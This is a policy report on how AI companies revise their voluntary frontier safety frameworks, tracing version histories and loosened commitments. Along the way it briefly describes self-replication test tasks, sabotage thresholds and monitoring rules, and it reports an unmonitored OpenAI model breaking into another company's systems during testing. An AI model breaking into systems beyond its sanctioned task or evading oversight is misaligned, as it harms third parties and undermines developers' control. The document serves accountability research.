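# How AI companies revise their voluntary safety frameworks, and what would make the revisions credible

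## What is a frontier safety framework, and what counts as revising one?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify and manage severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

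Most frameworks rest on conditional promises. The developer promises to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, and to stop if it cannot take them in time.

### From threshold to consequence

The first RSP, which Anthropic (2023) published on 19 September 2023, contains a complete chain of this kind. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

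For its capability threshold, Anthropic defined "early signs" as a 50% aggregate success rate on a listed set of tasks. A model also met this definition if it could reach that rate after extra training that cost less than 1% as much as its original training, since someone who stole the model could afford that much.

Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the trigger and the danger. For example, if a test triggers at a compute level of C, danger begins at 6C. A model that falls just short of C at one check is tested again just short of 4C, so Anthropic would find out before the model became dangerous. This safety margin depends on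 the sixfold estimate being about right, and Anthropic admitted that designing such tests was a young field.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. Using the model, inside or outside the company, required further safeguards, including having experts spend many hours trying to get dangerous help from it.

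If a model triggered a test and the security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause and investigate. A model close to the danger level would stay paused until the measures were in place. If a model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and its executives would consider deleting them. If the investigators concluded that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the RSP and resume training. From its first version on, the RSP therefore allowed Anthropic to end a pause by amending the document.

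OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches "High", and while it is still developing a model that reaches "Critical". On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet it, because with the right tools and access the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the designation required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

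METR surveyed twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the framework itself.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea took shape at METR, which was then called ARC Evals. Its proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), appeared a week after Anthropic's document, but the two organisations had worked together beforehand, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals and its collaborator Paul Christiano with the underlying design. METR described an RSP as a statement of which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on until the protections improve. A good one would cover five things:

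- limits: which test results would mean that further scaling is unsafe
- protections: which safeguards the developer needs in order to contain the risk
- evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs
- response: whether it is prepared to pause
- accountability: how outsiders can verify that it keeps its word, and how it avoids changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

METR hoped that the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry about the risks, because a developer would stop only if its tests found dangerous capabilities. It also saw RSPs as practice for later regulation rather than a replacement for it, and wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

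OpenAI followed with a first version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments turned the practice into something like an industry norm on 21 May 2024, when the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. According to the British press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), companies without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

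AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the wording of the commitments in a policy archive. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they chose them, and to make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they told the public and gave their reasons. Most signatories did not yet have a framework when they agreed to this minimal rule for revising one.

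### In what sense they are voluntary

No law required companies to write the early frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the RSP as a set of protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting". The Seoul commitments carry no penalty for a breach. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the same press release and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Each developer sets its own thresholds, designs or commissions the tests, judges whether a model has crossed one of the thresholds, and can change any of this.

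Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though it leaves the choice of thresholds largely to them. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, and it still called the RSP a voluntary framework when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The framework is voluntary in the sense that the company decides what to promise, but ignoring those promises can still have consequences, since customers, employees, governments and rival developers may have relied on them.

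### Versions and changes

A version is a text that the developer issues under its own number or effective date. But *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of the public revision record, found nine cases in which a developer changed the text but kept the same web address or version label, so two readers could have different documents with the same name.

Comparing whole versions is too coarse for most purposes, because a single revision can loosen one promise and tighten another. Zhu compares individual commitments, meaning statements in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly. A change to a commitment is *material* if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the developer is bound, what it must disclose, or what consequence follows. A material change is a *loosening* if the commitment binds less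 afterwards and a *tightening* if it binds more. Removing a commitment counts as loosening it. Changes to order, numbering or phrasing that alter none of the six are rewording.

The sentences below are invented. They show how a developer might move from version 1.0 of its framework to version 2.0.

| Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| We will test every new model for cyberattack capability before release. | Before we release any new model, we will test it for cyberattack capability. | Rewording: the same duty in a different order |
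| We will pause training if our security measures are not ready. | We may pause training if our security measures are not ready. | Loosening: a duty becomes an option |
| We will publish a summary of our test results. | (No such sentence) | Loosening: removal |
| We will repeat these tests every six months. | We will repeat these tests every three months. | Tightening: the trigger comes sooner |
| We will test every new model for biological-weapons capability before release. | We will test our most capable new models for biological-weapons capability before release and every three months afterwards. | Both ways: fewer models, more tests |

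The second row depends on one word. Zhu ranks verbs by how strongly they commit a developer. The strongest are "must", "will" and a plain statement of practice ("we test"), followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", then "recommend". The words that introduce a list can matter as much. A developer that promises to test for severe risks "including cyberattacks" has committed to testing for cyberattacks, so deleting the phrase is a material change, whereas "such as cyberattacks" would only have given an example.

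Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 54, or about one in six, strengthened a commitment in some respects and weakened it in others. Zhu's rule is to count these as weakenings and flag them, which tilts any simple tally towards weakening unless the total without them is also given. The distinction between material change and rewording seems easier to apply consistently. When a language model repeated the whole classification three times, the runs agreed almost perfectly on that distinction. This agreement shows that the rules are clear but not that they are the right ones, because no human other than Zhu coded the texts independently.

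These labels don't show how important a revision is. Dropping a redundant report and dropping a promise to pause both count as loosening, and loosening may be sensible if the old commitment took effort that would have done more good elsewhere.

### Amending, reinterpreting and breaking

In the hypothetical example, a developer promises to pause training if its security measures are not ready. If the measures are late, the developer can keep training in three ways, which differ in what an outsider could see.

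The company can *amend* the text by publishing a new version in which "will" has become "may". From then on, continued training complies with the framework. Anyone who has both versions can find the change, but they can't tell from the text whether anything changed inside the company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse. They argue that without a published explanation, outsiders have difficulty telling adaptation from weakening.

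A company can *reinterpret* its framework without changing the text. It might decide that a word such as "ready" means something less demanding than readers had assumed, or that a model has not crossed the threshold. Frameworks are often ambiguous enough to allow this. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic says it erred on the side of caution in such cases and put the safeguards in place; it activated its ASL-3 measures in May 2025. A company under more pressure could have resolved the same doubt the other way without revising its framework.

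A company and its readers can also interpret a framework differently from the start. Anthropic had described its policy as implicitly requiring a temporary pause if safety procedures fell behind. In a forum discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, one participant accepted that this might be technically true, but objected that people had taken it to mean Anthropic would stay paused until its safeguards were sufficient for more powerful models. The participant thought Anthropic was unlikely to do that.

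Or the company can *break* the promise by training anyway, while the text and its accepted meaning stay the same. Comparing documents doesn't reveal this. Someone has to know what the company did, so Anthropic's first RSP made one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for reporting any deficiencies to the board every quarter. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also committed to giving its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, enough oversight to identify non-compliance.

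Whether a company has broken its framework or kept to it can depend on the order of events. A company that trains a model its framework forbids and then amends the framework has broken its promise, but if it had made the amendment earlier the same day, it would have kept to its framework, even though the risk is the same.

A company can also change its conduct without changing its framework. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the RSP, in effect since July, as current. Such a pause is not a revision, though it may be a more important decision than many amendments.

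### The central problem

A promise means little if the company that made it can rewrite it whenever it likes. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when the company has most reason to change the text. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that readers had easily come away with the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or giving up its freedom to change course. He held Anthropic responsible for that impression. It is an understandable one, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, although the next sentence announces that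 Anthropic is updating it. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026 but did not lower any safeguard already in place, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains.

A safety commitment written before the science is mature may need revising. Biosafety rules cover pathogens that already exist, but in 2023 Anthropic was writing rules for systems nobody had built, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". A test may trigger too early or too late, and a safeguard that looked essential may prove useless against real attacks. If nobody could amend the framework, these mistakes would remain along with the good commitments.

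Both considerations can apply to the same decision. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra might have reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. The same day, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems during testing, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. That is a good reason to revise a framework, but the existing framework had also become burdensome to follow, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement alone which consideration will shape the new text.

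## How often are the frameworks revised, and can outsiders trace every version?

By September 2026, seven of the twelve developers with a safety framework had revised it at least once, issuing nineteen new versions between them.

Zhu collected the versions from the developers' websites and web archives, and the table below gives their dates. For thirteen of the nineteen revisions, Zhu also compared the old and new texts commitment by commitment. The last column gives the number of material changes found, including new, altered and deleted commitments.

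| Developer | Version | Date | Days since previous version | Material changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | – |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | 79 |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | not counted |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | not counted |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | 86 |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | 5 |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | not counted |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | not counted |
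| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | not counted |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | – |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | not counted |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | 32 |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 | 27 |
| xAI | First draft | 10 February 2025 | – | – |
| | Second draft | 20 February 2025 | 10 | 1 |
| | August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 181 | 34 |
| | December 2025 | 30 December 2025 | 132 | 9 |
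| | June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 182 | 44 |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | – | – |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 | 42 |
| Meta | 1.1 | 3 February 2025 | – | – |
| | 2 | 7 April 2026 | 428 | 81 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 8 February 2025 | – | – |
| | February 2026 | February 2026 | about a year | 21 |
| Naver | 2024 | 17 June 2024 | – | – |
| | 2.0 | 7 July 2026 | 750 | 24 |

The count for Naver, a South Korean internet company, is probably too high. Only a summary of its 2024 framework is public, so some commitments that look new may have been in the full text.

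Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026, and OpenAI appears to have published no successor to its April 2025 text by then. For the other five developers, the record ends with Zhu's collection in September, so any version they issued that autumn would be missing from the table. Google DeepMind listed the same four versions on its website in late July.

The remaining five developers, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA, had each published a single version. Magic's dates from July 2024 and the other four from February 2025. Seven of the twelve developers published their first framework between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. Revisions have no common date, but they have become more frequent, with one in 2024, eight in 2025 and ten in the first seven months of 2026. Anthropic made five of those ten.

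The average time between versions is not very informative. Anthropic's was 128 days, but five of its eight intervals were shorter than 45 days and two were longer than 280.

### Why the number of versions can mislead

A new version can be a new document or a few edits. Anthropic described version 3.0 of the RSP as a "comprehensive rewrite". It issued version 3.1 five weeks later, after readers had pointed out unclear wording, and said that neither of the two main edits significantly changed the substance. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0 and 5 in version 3.1, which fits Anthropic's descriptions. Counting versions gives the two revisions equal weight, and the four small updates that followed version 3.0 together count four times as much as the rewrite.

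Version numbers aren't a reliable guide to how much a framework changed, because each company has its own standard for what counts as a new whole-number version. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 contained 27 material changes, nearly as many as its version 3.0. A small edit can also matter a good deal. In version 2.2, Anthropic amended one footnote, but that footnote determined which insiders its ASL-3 security measures had to stop.

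Some changes don't appear in the numbered versions of a framework. With version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals with target dates, which it can change without issuing a new version of the RSP. The company archives the old goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One of them was to complete the first phase of a study of extreme security practices by 15 May 2026. Ten days before that date, Anthropic postponed the deadline to 30 September, saying it wanted to put the resources into broader security improvements first.

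On 19 October, Anthropic retired another goal, which had been due on 1 October. It concerned checks that the company trains its models in line with Claude's Constitution, its published account of how they should behave. Anthropic reported that it had met much of the goal but had tested its arguments about the models' alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running a promised check on samples of training data, because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic recorded these changes openly, with dates and reasons, but the RSP stayed at version 3.4 throughout, so a reader who followed only its version numbers would have seen no change since July.

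### When a framework stays the same

A framework may go unrevised because it still works or because nobody has reviewed it. In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss possible improvements every six months, and its next version appeared about a year later. The company may have held a discussion in between and decided to leave the text unchanged. Outsiders can't tell that such a review took place unless the developer announces it.

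The most important case is OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which was about 600 days old in early December 2026. Of the completed intervals in the table, only Naver's was longer. OpenAI had nevertheless said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it expected to keep updating the text as it learned more. There it also repeated the phrase "living document", which it had first used in *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

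There is some evidence that OpenAI left the text unchanged on purpose. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company presumably reread the older document then and chose to keep it. In August, OpenAI said it had created the framework well before models had the capabilities it addresses, to help plan what it would do when they emerged. The framework served that purpose when OpenAI applied its Critical threshold to Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the April 2025 text as sounding extremely high, but a model reached it less than seventeen months after OpenAI published that text.

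But by then OpenAI had already announced changes to the framework and introduced new rules outside it. For example, OpenAI now required monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Earlier monitoring had focused on the work OpenAI considered riskiest and had not covered all such runs.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dated most of the framework to 2023. That may be fair for the general approach, but it understates the April 2025 revision, which materially changed 32 of the 41 commitments that Zhu traced from the beta. Even counting only from 2025, the framework looks overdue for revision from August 2026 at the latest, because OpenAI had announced that it needed something broader but still had only the old text in place. For the sixteen months before that, the public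 evidence is consistent with either a stable framework or an overdue one.

### What developers publish about their revisions

Zhu sorted the revision accounts, meaning whatever a developer publishes to explain what changed, into four forms.

| Form of account | What the reader gets | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Redline | The new text with every insertion and deletion marked | 5: Anthropic 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 |
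| Itemised | A changelog that lists individual changes | 6: Anthropic 2.0 and 2.1, OpenAI 2, Google DeepMind 3.1, Meta 2, Microsoft February 2026 |
| Narrative | A description in prose, usually an announcement | 4: Anthropic 3.0, Google DeepMind 2.0 and 3.0, Naver 2.0 |
| None | Only the new text | 4: all of xAI's revisions |

Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained that revision in more than 14,000 words of prose. Microsoft's changelog, at the other extreme, ran to fewer than 300 words. Even the long changelogs and announcements don't identify many of the individual changes, so readers have to find those themselves.

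A redline shows every change, but someone still has to interpret it. The redline for version 3.1 of the RSP marks fifteen passages. Zhu judged six to be editorial and found that the other nine made up the five material changes. For two of these five, Anthropic published nothing stating whether the commitment became stronger or weaker.

In April 2026, Anthropic also went beyond its original promises, saying it would log all further changes both on its website and in a changelog inside the policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August as part of a series assessing the risks of its models, has a section on how the RSP had changed since the previous report.

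Anyone with both versions of a framework can find the changes with ordinary text-comparison software. Readers can follow xAI's revisions this way, even though xAI has explained none of them. Access to the old text therefore matters more than an explanation of the changes, because readers can work out unexplained changes themselves with some effort, but only if they have the old text.

### Whether the old texts survive

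Zhu used the developers' pages and announcements, along with the capture history of the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, to establish which versions existed. Fourteen of the files in the collection came from the Internet Archive rather than from a developer. For each file, Zhu recorded a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so anyone can later check whether a developer is still offering the same file.

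Zhu obtained a text for every known version of the voluntary frameworks, although the text for Naver's first version is only a summary. The three known texts that Zhu could not retrieve are all earlier versions of Anthropic's compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic issued them in December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026, and they were no longer on the portal that hosts the current version. The current changelog describes what changed each time, such as the March revision of the risk tiers in all four of the document's risk categories. But outsiders can check that description against the earlier versions only if they saved copies.

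This gap is more serious than it looks from the number three alone, because of the document's legal role. OpenAI makes the same division as Anthropic. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* names itself, not the Preparedness Framework, as the company's framework under California law.

A second problem is that developers replaced nine files without giving them a new label. Most of the replacements were harmless. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, OpenAI tidied its punctuation, and Microsoft repaired some broken text. Zhu's summary describes two of the nine replacements as material, but the detailed list places both material changes in one file, version 1.1 of Meta's framework.

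Meta dated a version of its framework 3 February 2025, but by 28 March a different text was available under the same label. The first text covered models that matched or exceeded the capabilities of existing frontier models, while the second covered only those that exceeded them. Meta also changed the condition under which it would not release a model to refer to "a threat scenario" instead of "a catastrophic outcome".

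Nine is also a minimum, because Zhu could detect a replacement only where a copy of the earlier file had survived. If a developer had replaced a file before anyone saved it, the collection would contain only the new version.

### Who is watching

Several outside projects track these documents. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies did not announce. It is the closest thing to a continuous public watch on the frameworks. But as Zhu points out, it documents individual edits without measuring how much of a revision goes unannounced or whether companies are more likely to mention tightening than loosening. Zhu's own collection can be used to measure both, but it is a research archive that someone has to update.

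The AGORA policy archive keeps the text of OpenAI's beta framework. Even while the original remains online, an independent copy is useful because the developer can't alter it.

Commercial monitors cover more companies but concentrate on other documents. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* automatically tracks 59 AI platforms and more than 9,000 provisions. Its recent entries, from autumn 2026, concerned privacy policies, terms of service and usage policies. These documents affect customers directly but don't set out when a company would stop training a dangerous model.

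Any such monitor compares saved copies of public pages. It can catch an unannounced edit, a deleted page or a file that changed but kept its old label, if it saved the page beforehand. Software can find the edits, but someone who understands the framework has to decide which are material. Documents behind an access portal, such as Anthropic's compliance document, are harder to follow.

Outside monitors cannot see a new rule until the company publishes it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on how to report breaches of the RSP and how the company protects people who report them. It published the new text on 24 March, so for several weeks outsiders could read only a different version from the one employees were using.

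## What has changed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy?

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. The current version requires it to stop only under conditions that depend on its rivals. Otherwise, Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards and publicly explain why it thinks continuing is justified. Most of this shift happened in version 3.0, although version 2.0 had already replaced many fixed rules with judgement.

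### Version 1.0: safety levels and a promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophes as harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) ranked models by how close they came to making such a catastrophe possible. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, clearly posed no such risk. An ASL-2 model showed early signs of dangerous abilities. It might know things about biological weapons that a search engine wouldn't find, but be too unreliable to be useful. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, but withdrew that promise in version 2.1.

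Under this scheme, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures required at their level. Anthropic later called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic set many details in advance. For example, it listed five sample tasks for testing whether a model could copy itself and survive. They included writing a simple worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal access keys. Each was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries.

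In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic said it would not justify carrying on by counting other companies' language models as part of the normal background risk, because the danger from those models "does not mean it is acceptable" for its own to be dangerous. Thirteen months later, in a footnote to version 2.0, it reserved the option of lowering its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. By version 3.0, rivals' behaviour had become its main reason for rewriting the policy.

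### Version 2.0: from fixed tests to an argument

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with an "affirmative case", a written argument that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. The case required Anthropic to identify the most likely ways of causing harm with the model and to test for the necessary skills, with results that gave strong evidence the model lacked them. Anthropic also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out of the model, and to forecast how much the results might improve with further training.

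This change loosened the policy by removing the fixed pass mark Anthropic had to meet, but it also tightened it by putting the burden of proof on the company. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

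Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety margin, saying that nobody could yet be confident how large it should be. The figure had looked like one of the most exact promises in version 1.0, but Anthropic did not know how to keep it in at least one domain. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company acknowledged that its tests in that domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the margin. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

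In version 2.0, Anthropic changed the threshold for autonomous replication from a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards to a checkpoint. A model that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks would need further testing, and Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached that point. The company wrote that it had chosen the original threshold while it was still working out what the threat was, and that it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could automate AI research.

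In version 1.0, Anthropic expected experts to spend "at least many dozens of hours" on each dangerous topic, trying to get harmful help from the model. Version 2.0 instead specified the result the safeguards had to achieve, which was robustness to persistent attempts at misuse. It left the number of hours and the pass mark open because Anthropic wanted to be able to adapt the safeguards as it learned more.

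The security standard became narrower at the same time. In 2023, Anthropic had promised that even states would be unable to steal an ASL-3 model's weights "without significant expense". The 2024 standard still covered state programmes that attack many targets at once, but excluded those that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic argued that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm the excluded programmes could do. Its changelog described the change as clarifying which attackers were in scope, but anyone who had relied on the 2023 wording now had a weaker commitment.

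If safeguards were late, Anthropic now had options short of a pause. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" but were quicker to implement, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network. If even these were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the one it could not yet secure. This last resort was stricter than in version 1.0, which had promised only to consider deletion, though Anthropic added that it should rarely be necessary. Anthropic also replaced its promise to plan its finances for a pause with a weaker promise to set expectations with "internal stakeholders".

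The clearest tightening was in the documentation requirements. Staff now had to write a Capability Report arguing that a model was below the thresholds, or a Safeguards Report arguing that the protections met the required standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, but they had to share it and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before going ahead. Anthropic also promised to publish summaries of these reports and to commission an outside check, about once a year, of whether it had followed its procedures.

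### Version 3.0: company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now keeps one list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and another of safeguards it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

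| What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams to make novel weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and propose policies for early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security that could resist many state attackers |
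| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess models' alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor a company's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

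The two lists are closest where Anthropic already has safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee this. It does not say whether it expects to meet them for novel weapons. For automated research, it writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

Anthropic says it made the split because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

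Anthropic wrote in its announcement that in 2023 it had hoped governments would see the danger by the time models reached the higher safety levels, and would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. Instead, policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic was also unsure whether its models had crossed the thresholds, which made it harder to persuade others to act.

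Some future safeguards also looked unachievable. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but doubted it could do the same for the next levels. It rejected the option of defining those levels so that they were easy to meet, because that would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

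### What Anthropic stopped promising

The table compares version 3.0 with version 2.0, the last major revision before it.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Security is not ready for a new model | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Delay only under conditions that depend on rival developers |
| Anthropic cannot protect a model's weights | "we will delete model weights" | No equivalent |
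| A released model lacks adequate safeguards | "we will de-deploy the model" | No equivalent |
| When to assess models | After a rise of "4x or more in Effective Compute", or six months of other improvements | Every three to six months for all released models, and when Anthropic releases one it judges "significantly more capable" |
| The evidence is inconclusive | Treat the threshold as crossed | "discuss whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds" |
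| Weapons covered by the thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Continuing assessment, including specialised tests | No entry in the list of thresholds |
| A model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | Notify the US government | No equivalent |

The pause used to depend on how capable Anthropic's model was and how good Anthropic's security was, both of which the company could assess itself. To determine whether it must delay under version 3.0, Anthropic also needs to know what its competitors have built and how well they protect it, and it admits that it will often lack this information. It promised to keep its existing measures against known weapons "equally or more robust" over time, but it gave up the automatic consequences that would have followed at higher levels of capability.

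The loss of the fourfold trigger matters most for models Anthropic has not released. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to fully assess a new model if it improved as much as it would have with four times the training, even if nobody outside the company was using it. Under version 3.0, a report covers an unreleased model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Such models include, at a minimum, any the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

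In version 2.0, Anthropic warned that effective compute was a fairly new concept and that it might switch to a similar measure. Version 3.0 drops effective compute without replacing it, and the announcement does not mention the change. However, the new reporting schedule applies to every released model, even if none has improved since the last report.

The rule for inconclusive evidence may have been the greater loss, because tests of biological knowledge had become so ambiguous. Under version 2.0, such evidence led to stronger safeguards by default. Anthropic can still choose caution, but for future thresholds version 3.0 requires only that it explain its view.

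The announcement gives no specific reason for dropping radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds or for leaving out cyberattacks. In the policy, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to focus on its highest-priority catastrophic risks, and that it deals with other concerns and legal duties in separate documents.

### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and external review

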